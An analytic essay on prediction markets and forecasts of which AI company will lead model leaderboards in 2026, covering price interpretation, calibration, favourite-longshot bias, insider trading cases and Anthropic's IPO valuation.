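A Polymarket contract on Google for October cost 8 cents on 27 September (Humphries, *Best AI Model Odds*, 2026). By 13 October it stood at 70%, with Anthropic at 23%, Meta at 3.5% and OpenAI below 1% (商傳媒, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*).

Google won on Polymarket. Kalshi listed three models for the month, and none was first at 10 a.m. on the 31st, so all Yes buyers on Kalshi lost and all No buyers were paid. The simplest explanation is that the winning Google model was not on Kalshi's list. It was probably Argon, because a Google model was already leading the board the day before the Carbon announcement.

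For every Kalshi contract to settle No, an unlisted model had to be in first place when Kalshi checked, so the two-hour gap between the checks can't explain the result by itself.

The same thing had happened in July, when traders exchanged $1.69 million of Kalshi contracts, and again in September. Anthropic won on Polymarket in both months. Kalshi's terms let it add contracts whenever it sees a need, but the list is hard to keep complete. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks.

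So the prices in a named-model market should often add up to less than a dollar. No listed model won in three of the fifteen settled months, and all three were among the last four. If that 20% rate held, the fair prices of the listed models would total 80 cents, and scaling them up to a dollar would overstate each model's chance of winning.

### From a price to a probability

At any moment, a contract has an ask, the lowest price at which someone will sell, and a bid, the highest price at which someone will buy. The price on the screen may instead be the last trade, which may be hours old, or the midpoint between bid and ask.

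Polymarket's market *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows how the midpoint works. One range of values showed 65.5%, but nobody could trade at that price at that moment, because Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7, and 65.5 is halfway between 62.7 and 68.3.

The year-end AI market on Kalshi had narrower spreads. Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, recorded these prices in early April 2026. The bids and midpoints follow from them:

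| | Yes ask | No ask | Yes bid | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 41¢ | 61¢ | 39¢ | 40¢ |
| Gemini | 29¢ | 73¢ | 27¢ | 28¢ |
| ChatGPT | 20¢ | 81¢ | 19¢ | 19.5¢ |
| Grok | 14¢ | 87¢ | 13¢ | 13.5¢ |
| Sum | 104¢ | – | 98¢ | 101¢ |

Only one company can win, so the true probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The asks totaled 104 cents even without the smaller candidates, and the bids totaled 98 cents.

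If the Yes bids added up to more than a dollar, traders could make a riskless profit by betting against every candidate. With four candidates and at most one winner, at least three of the four No contracts pay $1 each. Buying all four costs $4 minus the sum of the Yes bids, so if the bids added up to $1.05, a trader would pay $2.95 and receive at least $3. Traders should quickly close a gap like that. The sum of displayed prices can stay further from 100%, because traders may not be able to trade at those prices. On 24 March, the displayed prices for the four leading companies in Polymarket's June market added up to 116.4%, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that compares the exchanges' prices.

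The usual correction is to divide each price by the sum of all the prices:

implied probability = price / sum of the prices of all possible winners

This assumes the excess is spread in proportion to price, which is often wrong for outsiders. Kalshi's prices move in steps of one cent, so a company with almost no chance can't trade at a tenth of a cent. Ten such companies at one cent each would add ten points to the sum.

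Fees and waiting time add to the cost of a contract. For someone who buys Yes and holds it until settlement:

break-even probability = (price + fee) × (1 + r × t)

Here r is the yearly interest the money could earn elsewhere and t is the time to settlement in years. On 3 April, 272 days before the end of the year, the Claude contract cost 41 cents. If the fee is one cent and the interest rate is 4%, the buyer breaks even when the chance of a Claude win is about 43%. By the same calculation, buying No at 61 cents makes sense only if that chance is below about 36%. A trader who put the chance between 36% and 43% would have no reason to trade, even though the bid and ask were only two cents apart. This range would be narrower if the exchange paid interest on the stake.

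Actual fees may be lower than in this example. By 20 May, Polymarket had collected $3,100 in fees on about $5 million of trading in the June contract, or 0.06%.

The wait for settlement affects prices most for companies with almost no chance of winning. In mid-August, a trader who was certain that a company would not finish the year in first place could have bought No on it for 99 cents and earned one cent by 31 December. At 4% interest, the same money would have earned about 1.5 cents elsewhere. A price of one or two cents can therefore remain even if no informed trader thinks the company has a chance. Traders can also sell before settlement, so a buyer of a cheap contract may only be betting that the next announcement will raise its price.

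Missing outcomes are a bigger problem than interest. Polymarket's October 2025 market had 23 contracts, including "Other" and ten placeholders, "Company A" to "Company J", for companies that might turn up later. Kalshi's year-end market on coding models has nine contracts and no catch-all. It pays according to LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly rewritten. In August, Abacus.AI was fifth on that ranking but had no contract. If an unlisted company wins, all nine contracts pay nothing, as 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) explains. A panel of eight reviewers put the chance of this at 9.5%.

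### The year-end 2026 market

On 14 August, Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of 2026 had Claude at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and Grok at 9.4%, with more than $8.72 million traded, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026). These prices add up to 90.1% because the market also listed other candidates.

| | As displayed | If the three were the only candidates | If all prices added up to 104% |
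|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.2% | 73.5% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT | 14.5% | 16.1% | 13.9% |
| Grok | 9.4% | 10.4% | 9.0% |
| All others | 9.9% | 0% | 13.4% |

Dividing by 90.1 gives Claude 73.5%, but that would be right only if Google and every other company had no chance. The last column uses 104%, the sum of the prices Octagon AI recorded in February for the same market's five listed candidates. A reasonable reading of the August prices is about a 64 to 66% chance for Anthropic, before fees and interest.

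The favourite had changed since the start of the year. In December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and a 65% chance at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Google was still the year-end favourite in early February. Anthropic then began its run of monthly wins and had passed Google in the year-end market by early April. The price-tracking site Prediction Hunt listed Claude at 59% in mid-May.

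| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Kalshi | – | 51% | – | 24% | Solflare |
| 7 February | Kalshi | 21% | 48% | 14% | 19% | Octagon AI |
| 3 April | Kalshi | 41% | 29% | 20% | 14% | Octagon AI |
| Early April | Kalshi | 51% | 26% | 15% | – | Solflare |
| 13 May | Kalshi | 59% | 19% | 18% | 7% | Prediction Hunt |
| 14 August | Kalshi | 66.2% | – | 14.5% | 9.4% | Lance! |
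| 27 September | Polymarket | 76% | – | 9% | – | Humphries |

A dash means the source gave no price for that company. The two April rows differ by ten points for Anthropic, either because the price moved within a few days or because the sites showed different kinds of quote. The exchanges can also disagree. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* gives a Polymarket price of 3 cents for xAI in late July, while Kalshi had it at 9.4% in mid-August.

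The September price of 76 cents for Anthropic is too old to use as a current forecast, because Google has since taken the lead. Polymarket's late-November price for Google covered only the end of that month, so it didn't account for possible December releases by rivals. On 24 November, Carbon was the favourite in Kalshi's December model market.

DeFi Rate says year-end contracts shouldn't be read as forecasts for December because their deadlines differ. This seems wrong for Polymarket, where the rules of the year-end and December contracts both set the check at noon on 31 December. The two should trade at almost the same price, and any lasting gap would more likely reflect thin trading than a different view of who will lead.

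## How far the prices can be trusted

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 66% chance happen about 66% of the time, events given a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time, and so on. It takes many forecasts to check this, because a single event can't show whether 66% was the right number. The Brier score sums up a set of forecasts in one figure. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

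where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a company leads in three months out of four. One forecaster gives it 75% every month. Another gives it 90% in the three months when it leads and 30% in the month when it doesn't. The 75% forecaster scores (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²)/4 = 0.1875, and the other scores (3 × 0.1² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.03. The worse score belongs to the forecaster with perfect calibration, who had no idea which month would be different. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use a formula from 1973 that separates the two skills:

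Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, and here it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Resolution is 0 for the 75% forecaster and 0.1875 for the other forecaster, whose calibration error is 0.03. A market can therefore have a good Brier score and still misprice its cheapest contracts.

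### What the large studies found

In *Makers or Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied Kalshi's prices from its launch in 2021 to April 2025. They kept the 46,282 contracts that were open for at least a day and had at least $1,000 of trading. For each contract, they took the last price and any earlier prices at 24-hour intervals, going back ten days. This gave 313,972 prices, counting the Yes and No sides separately.

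The prices were informative, since contracts with higher prices won more often and the average error shrank as closing time approached. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Researchers have described this pattern, called the favourite–longshot bias, in betting since at least 1949. On a cheap contract, a small error in probability can cause a large percentage loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average.

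People who accepted an existing offer lost 31% on average, and people who posted an offer and waited for a taker lost 10%. These averages count every price equally, however little money was traded at it. Bürgi and colleagues sorted the contracts into five groups by trading volume and found the bias in all five. They also found it in every year, though it was weaker in 2025.

The evidence from Polymarket is less tidy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026, and their result depends on how they average:

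| What gets equal weight | Return on purchases below 10¢ | Return on purchases at 90¢ or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as all the companies in one month's AI market. Cheap contracts did worst in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on cheap contracts. The monthly AI markets have many contracts, so the negative figures probably describe them better. The dollar-weighted loss is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

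Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also give figures for technology contracts alone. Cheap ones lost 20.7% and expensive ones earned 0.8% when each contract is weighted equally. When each dollar is weighted equally, cheap ones lost 18.9%, but that interval again includes zero. People spent $260 million on technology contracts over the whole period. DeFi Rate's volumes for the monthly AI markets from August 2025 to March 2026 add up to about $127 million. If the two sources count volume in a similar way, those markets may account for a large part of the spending on technology contracts.

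### A 3% price on an outsider

The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all their Kalshi Yes contracts gives a rough correction:

chance of winning, in % = 1.034 × price in cents − 1.736

The line converts a price of 3 cents to a 1.4% chance, 66 cents to 66.5% and 97 cents to 98.6%. It is too crude for the lowest prices, since it gives a negative chance at 1 cent. If a 3-cent contract on Polymarket lost 20.7%, the average loss on cheap technology contracts, its chance would be 2.4%. So a 3-cent price on an outsider is better read as a chance of about 1.5 to 2.5%.

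The gap between price and true chance hardly matters for one company, but it adds up over a long list. Ten outsiders priced at 3 cents each imply a combined chance of 30%, while their true combined chance might be 14 to 24%. Dividing each price by the sum of all prices doesn't fix this.

Interest rates can raise an outsider's price in a long-dated contract, but they can't explain much of the Kalshi result because it covers only the last ten days.

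The bias does tend to grow with time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on both exchanges up to December 2025 and estimated a slope b in

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

If a is near zero, a slope of 1 means good calibration, and a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. Across all topics on Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. Political contracts were much further off. With a slope of 1.83, a 70-cent political contract a week before closing had about an 83% chance of paying out. Le has no separate category for technology and estimates that roughly half of the variation between slopes is noise, so there is little basis for applying the political figure to AI companies.

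Even the average slope can mislead in a single case. Google's contract for October 2026 cost 8 cents on 27 September, 34 days before settlement. Setting *a* to zero and using a slope of 1.32 lowers the implied probability from 8% to 3.8%, but Google won, and anyone who bought at 8 cents made a return of 1,150%.

### Whether a price is the traders' average belief

Calibration compares prices with results. Economists also disagree about how prices relate to traders' beliefs, and the answer depends on assumptions about how much each trader bets.

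In a model that Manski published in 2006, which Bürgi and colleagues summarise, traders don't mind risk and put all their money on the side they prefer. Suppose everyone has $1 and the price of Yes is p. A trader who thinks the chance is above p buys 1/p Yes contracts, and everyone else buys 1/(1 − p) No contracts. Each Yes needs a matching No, so if s is the share of traders who buy Yes,

s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p), which gives s = p

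At a price of 66 cents, then, 66% of traders think the chance is above 66%, and the price reveals nothing more. The average belief is lowest if the Yes buyers are all barely above p and the No buyers are all at zero, which gives p × p. It is highest if the Yes buyers are all certain and the No buyers are all just below p:

p² ≤ average belief ≤ 2p − p²

A price of 66 cents is compatible with any average belief from 44% to 88%. For a price of 3 cents, the range is 0.1% to 6%.

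Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in 2006 with more cautious traders, and Gjerstad had reached a similar result in 2004. Their traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, so they bet more when they disagree more with the price but never risk everything. A trader with wealth w who believes the chance is q buys

w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, and a negative number means buying No. With $100 and a belief of 80%, such a trader would buy about 62 contracts at 66 cents, for $41. Manski's trader would spend the full $100. Purchases of Yes and No balance only when p equals the average of everyone's q, weighted by wealth. The price is then exactly the average belief of the traders' money.

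However, He and Treich showed in 2017 that this result fails for every other attitude to risk in the same standard family. Real traders probably fall somewhere between the two models, and in either model one rich trader can count for more than a thousand poor ones. For forecasting, the track record matters more than the average belief, because traders can agree with one another and be wrong. Even a good overall record doesn't show that a market's most extreme prices are right. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) makes this point about election markets, which have beaten polls over long horizons.

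### The record of the leadership contracts

A proper test would take the price of every company one month and one week before each settlement and compare it with the result. The prices that The Deep View, Humphries, 商傳媒 and DeFi Rate recorded allow only a rough look at Polymarket's Google contracts:

| Price recorded | Google to lead at the end of | Price | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
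| December 2025 | June 2026 | 65% | Lost | 0.42 |
| December 2025 | March 2026 | 74% | Lost | 0.55 |
| 27 September 2026 | October 2026 | 8% | Won | 0.85 |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | 70% | Won | 0.09 |
| 24 November 2026 | November 2026 | 97.25% | Almost certainly won | 0.001 |

The prices did well within three weeks of settlement and badly before that, but the sample is too small to show poor calibration. The two errors from December 2025 have the same cause, Anthropic's rise in February, and journalists are more likely to write about a market when the lead is about to change.

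The prices have to beat a simple rule, which is to give last month's winner an 86% chance of winning again. Over the fifteen settled months from August 2025 to October 2026, the winning company stayed the same in twelve of fourteen month-to-month steps, so this rule would have had a Brier score of about 0.12. The 86% comes from the same months, so that score slightly overstates the rule's accuracy. If month-ahead prices score no lower than 0.12, a forecaster learns nothing from them beyond what the last result already showed.

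Showing that anyone can beat the market on these contracts would take a very long time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's needs about 350 settled predictions to have an 80% chance of proving it. At one leadership question a month, collecting that many would take about 29 years.

### AI systems as rival forecasters

Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier language models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket for 57 days, according to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The Kalshi losses seem less bad given that Bürgi's team found an average return of −20% for contracts there, although the two figures weight trades differently. A model can also forecast well and still lose money, because profit depends partly on the timing and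 size of its bets.

Brier scores avoid that problem. On ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions, the best models scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. Members of the public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096. So the crowd's forecast contained information the models had missed. But the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which are far behind today's, and the newer results in *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation. These results therefore don't show how current frontier models compare with market prices.

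### People who know in advance

In the AI markets, hundreds of employees may know when a model will come out, and some of them know how it scored in Arena's private tests. Most people who bet on an election have no private knowledge of the result.

OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 over insider trading on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson told Wired that company policy forbids such trading, and The Information also reported the dismissal. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, so it isn't known whether they involved a leadership contract. The Wired report also mentions 77 suspicious positions in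 60 Polymarket wallets (trading accounts), but these haven't been shown to be insider trades.

The Google case is better documented. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from bets on the most-searched people of 2025. He allegedly changed his bets between October and December as Google's internal data changed, according to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*. Google put him on leave and said the tool he had used was open to all employees. Hively's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that other traders had already spotted the account. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). These bets were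 about search trends, but Google's models are in the AI leadership markets every month.

US law on such trades is still unsettled. On 26 October, a federal court in New York let the first insider-trading indictment over prediction markets go to trial, against a soldier who allegedly bet on a secret military operation in Venezuela. According to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026), the judge held that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information. That holding could matter for company employees too, because it doesn't require the information to belong to the government. The judge left for trial the question of whether these contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract that the law regulates.

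Both exchanges now ban insider trading. Polymarket recently rewrote its rules to state the ban more clearly. Kalshi imposed a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine on a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast over about $4,000 of trades, Fortune (2026) reported. But the platforms had earlier courted people with inside information on the grounds that such people add a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

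That argument is partly right. If a Google employee had known in late September that a very strong model was coming, buying at 8 cents would have pushed the price up and given everyone who read it a better forecast. But the people who sold at 8 cents would have lost 92 cents on each contract. If sellers expect this to happen often, they will ask for higher prices or leave, and the market will then gather less information from everyone else. An employee with a bet also has a reason to want a release moved by a few days, which is bad for the employer and for the forecast.

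Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of informed trading in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Trades moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad ones, as one would expect if some traders there know more. But market makers, the professional traders who keep offers open, earned twice as much per contract in the single-name markets. Bartlett attributes this to ordinary traders buying too much Yes in markets that mostly settle No, which earns market makers more than they lose to insiders. People who buy cheap contracts on unlikely winners may therefore be paying for much of the insiders' gains.

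A sudden price jump with no public news deserves some weight, because an employee may have caused it by trading on inside information. It shouldn't get too much weight, because a Google employee may know Google's release date but not Anthropic's, and first place depends on both.

### Thin trading, fake trading and disputed results

A displayed price may be available for only a small trade. Bürgi and colleagues show a Kalshi inflation market in May 2025 where the best Yes offer was 32 cents, with only $33.60 available at that price. Anyone with $34 could have moved the best offer to 33 cents, though moving it further would have taken more than $3,300. Trading in all of Kalshi's contracts on the top model for June 2026 totaled about $60,000. In a market that small, a change of one or two cents may reflect a single person's order.

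High volume doesn't prove that a price is good either, because some of it can be wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe screened for this by measuring how concentrated each wallet's trading partners were. They squared each partner's share of the wallet's volume and added up the results, so a wallet with one partner scores 1 and a wallet with two equal partners scores 0.5. About 17.7% of wallets scored 0.5 or more, but they made only 3.9% of purchases by value. The screen wrongly flags a newcomer who has made a single trade, and it misses a wash trader who spreads trades over many wallets. The figures cover all of Polymarket, so the share in the AI markets could be higher or lower.

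A trader could also try to change the result itself, because the contracts pay out on a public vote. Between models of nearly equal strength, an 11-point gap on Arena corresponds to about 1.6 percentage points of win rate. A model with 10,000 votes could close that gap with roughly 330 extra wins, if most of its opponents are about as strong. That is not many votes when some months' contracts involve millions of dollars. But the trader would have to recognise the model from its answers, since only votes cast before the names appear count, and would have to go through many comparisons that don't include it. Arena could also notice and discard the votes. The risk is greatest when two companies are a point or two apart on the last day of the month.

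Disputes over who won should be rarer here than in markets on wars or politics, because the leaderboard is public and the time for checking it is fixed. On Kalshi as a whole, 98.6% of the contracts past their closing date had a definite Yes or No result by the end of 2025, according to Le. The remaining room for dispute is mostly in the wording of the rules, such as whether hidden decimals break a tie. Traders who expect a close finish have to price in that ambiguity, so in those months the price is partly a forecast of how the exchange will interpret its own rules.

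## Forecasts from panels, scenarios and investors

Forecasting websites, research panels and scenario writers also estimate who will lead, usually without real money at stake. Investors do so indirectly when they value AI companies. Many of these forecasts extend years ahead, and few define leadership as first place on Arena.

### First place on a leaderboard

Good Judgment Open is a public website where volunteers post probabilities and compete on accuracy. The site's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) asked whose model would rank first on Arena's text board on 13 November 2026, and used nearly the same tie-breaks as Kalshi's contracts. In January 2026, the crowd gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13%, any Chinese organisation 10% and everyone else 2%.

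Google was almost certainly first on that date, since it won the October contract and was still leading on 18 November. If so, the forecast's squared error on Google is 0.35, compared with 0.69 for a forecast that gave all six answers equal probability. But Anthropic won every monthly contract from February to September, so the same forecast would have looked wrong for most of the year.

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) ranks models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. The question opened in February with 16.67% on each of six answers, which is only an equal starting split, and no later figure is known.

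Manifold, where people trade with play money, had a market for January 2026 that combined three sources: Arena, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and LM Council's comparison of more than 20 benchmarks. The company leading at least two of them would win. Using three sources stops the quirks of one leaderboard from deciding the result, but there is no clear winner if each source has a different leader.

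Some forecasters name a winner without giving a probability. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* picked Anthropic to have the best AI systems at the end of the year, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. The author, who used to make forecasts at Google, ranked five companies from 1 (best) to 5 on five factors:

| | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automated research | Average |
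|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average. The author chose Anthropic because he gave more weight to talent and to automated research, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI development. He didn't state the weights, but the ranks show roughly what they must have been. If those two factors count w times as much as the others, the totals are

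Anthropic: 11 + 2w
Google: 4 + 6w
OpenAI: 10 + 4w

and the lowest total wins. Anthropic passes Google when w is above 1.75. At w = 3, Google and OpenAI tie at 22, which matches the author's tie for second place. Picking Anthropic therefore requires counting talent and automated research nearly twice as heavily as the other three factors. The author named no leaderboard, so nobody can settle the forecast cleanly. In early December, it was right on the Intelligence Index and wrong on Arena.

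*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier in October as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Benaich invests in AI companies, and his annual report includes predictions that he later grades. One of them, in State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, is that a Chinese developer will overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. By the last update, Chinese models had reached the top five on broad leaderboards but not first place.

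Two other well-known sources are of little help with this question. According to RAND, the RAND Forecasting Initiative collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, but it has closed and is now a read-only archive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the main results of the institute's November and December 2025 survey, and none of them is about which company will lead.

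The panel's record on the speed of progress is another reason to treat its forecasts with caution. Its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that this meant solving just 5 of 15 problems.

There is no known current forecast, from any platform or panel, of who will lead the Epoch Capabilities Index or the Intelligence Index.

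### First to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions vary. Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities without trading. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075.

In November 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 35.2%, OpenAI 21.5% and Anthropic 17.7%. The latest known split is from June 2026, in a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*. By then, 78 forecasters gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. Anthropic had passed OpenAI but still trailed Alphabet, even though it had won the last four monthly contracts on Arena's leaderboard.

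A forecaster could hold both views without contradiction, because AGI may be years away. On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, according to Metaculus. The chance that a company is first can be written as a sum over future years:

P(company is first) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(company is ahead in year t, if AGI arrives then)

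If most of the probability lies between 2028 and 2036, being ahead now adds little to the current leader's odds unless its lead is likely to last. Unreleased models also count toward being ahead in this formula. The first developer might not be one of today's companies. Metaculus forecasters give an 87% chance that it will be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project.

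Manifold has similar markets, and The Information reported around the end of 2025 that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, was the favourite in two of them. The winner can depend on a market's exact wording. The rules of Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* require the winner both to achieve AGI and to be the first to show it publicly, so a company that achieved it first but kept its system secret could lose to a slower rival. The university option would win if Stanford University built the system with Google's money, but Google would win if the two worked together and Google led the research.

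Other markets pay when a company says it has AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, Kalshi prices in June 2026 implied a 73% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031. The company must explicitly state that it has achieved AGI, so terms like "near-AGI" don't count. At the time, Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI itself was December 2032, so they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2030. Part of the gap is probably because a company can announce AGI before most people would agree that it has achieved it.

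Markets on which company will announce AGI therefore also measure how willing each company is to make the claim. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave OpenAI a 12% chance of announcing it before 2027, Anthropic and xAI 11% each, and Google DeepMind 10%. Only ten people had traded, and the differences are too small to mean anything.

### A lead measured in months

Scenario writers describe one possible future in detail and usually don't assign probabilities to individual companies. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. It uses a fictional leading American developer, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company, and places OpenBrain's competitors 3 to 9 months behind it in late 2025.

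In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked it against events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they wrote that the race was closer than they had predicted, with "more like a 0-2 month lead" between the top American companies.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index fit the lower estimate, a lead of 0 to 2 months. Frontier models gain about 15 points a year on the index, so a lead of that length would be at most 2.5 points, while a lead of 3 to 9 months would be about 4 to 11. OpenAI was two points ahead of Anthropic in September 2026, and the two were level in November. The gap between their best unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

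Some leads have lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model's run ends when any other model passes it, including a newer one from the same developer, so rivals took at least that long to catch up.

A lead of 0 to 2 months also doesn't show who is ahead. In a comment on AI Futures Project's site, a reader objected that the update named no leader and that the companies were ahead in different areas. For forecasting, the small gap matters more than the lack of a named leader, because a single new flagship model can erase a two-month lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced their flagship models between September and November.

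There is no known newer estimate of the lead from the same authors. AI Futures Project published updates in April and August 2026, but they are about when advanced AI will arrive. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, is a policy recommendation and not a prediction, as Timewell explains.

### What investors are forecasting

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December.

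That is a rise of 65% in just over a week, and no known change on the leaderboards explains it. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 before the listing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before the listing, and it was still the latest frontier model on 4 December.

In theory, a company is worth the profits that investors expect from it, with later profits counting for less:

value = Σ expected profit in year t / (1 + r)^t

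Here r is the yearly return that investors demand. A better model can raise expected profits, but so can lower costs, loyal customers or higher prices. Both companies also have to pay for computing power they have committed to buy, which Parekh puts at about $895 billion for Anthropic and about $750 billion for OpenAI. If investors become nervous about AI in general, r rises and every AI company's value falls, whichever one has the best model. By the day of Anthropic's listing, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, and the analyst Janice Quek told WGCU that many people were worried about an AI bubble.

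The supply of shares matters too. Employees usually can't sell until three to six months after a listing, but Anthropic let non-founders sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026).

OpenAI has no public share price. Its $1.25 trillion valuation comes from its last private funding round, so it doesn't change daily as Anthropic's does. Alphabet's share price is even less useful here, because it also reflects search, advertising and YouTube.

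Even Anthropic's value depends on how people count its shares. CNA gives about $1.63 trillion at $122.18 a share, which implies 13.3 billion shares. TRT Haber gives $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, when the price was $97.17, which implies 18.1 billion. The larger number probably includes shares that the company has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. The choice makes a big difference:

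| | 13.3 billion shares | 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First closing price, $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| Price on 3 December, $122.18 | $1.63 trillion | $2.21 trillion |

On 3 December, Anthropic was worth 30% more than OpenAI if promised shares are excluded, and 77% more if they are included. Private valuations usually include them, so the larger figure is probably the fairer comparison.

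People also bet on these values directly. By 28 October, traders had traded $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's listing and about $3 million on its closing market value, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Each sum is larger than the $1.95 million traded on November's best model by 24 November.

On 4 November, a smaller market on Polymarket about the valuation at listing had these prices:

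| Valuation | Price |
|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 2% |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6% |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% |

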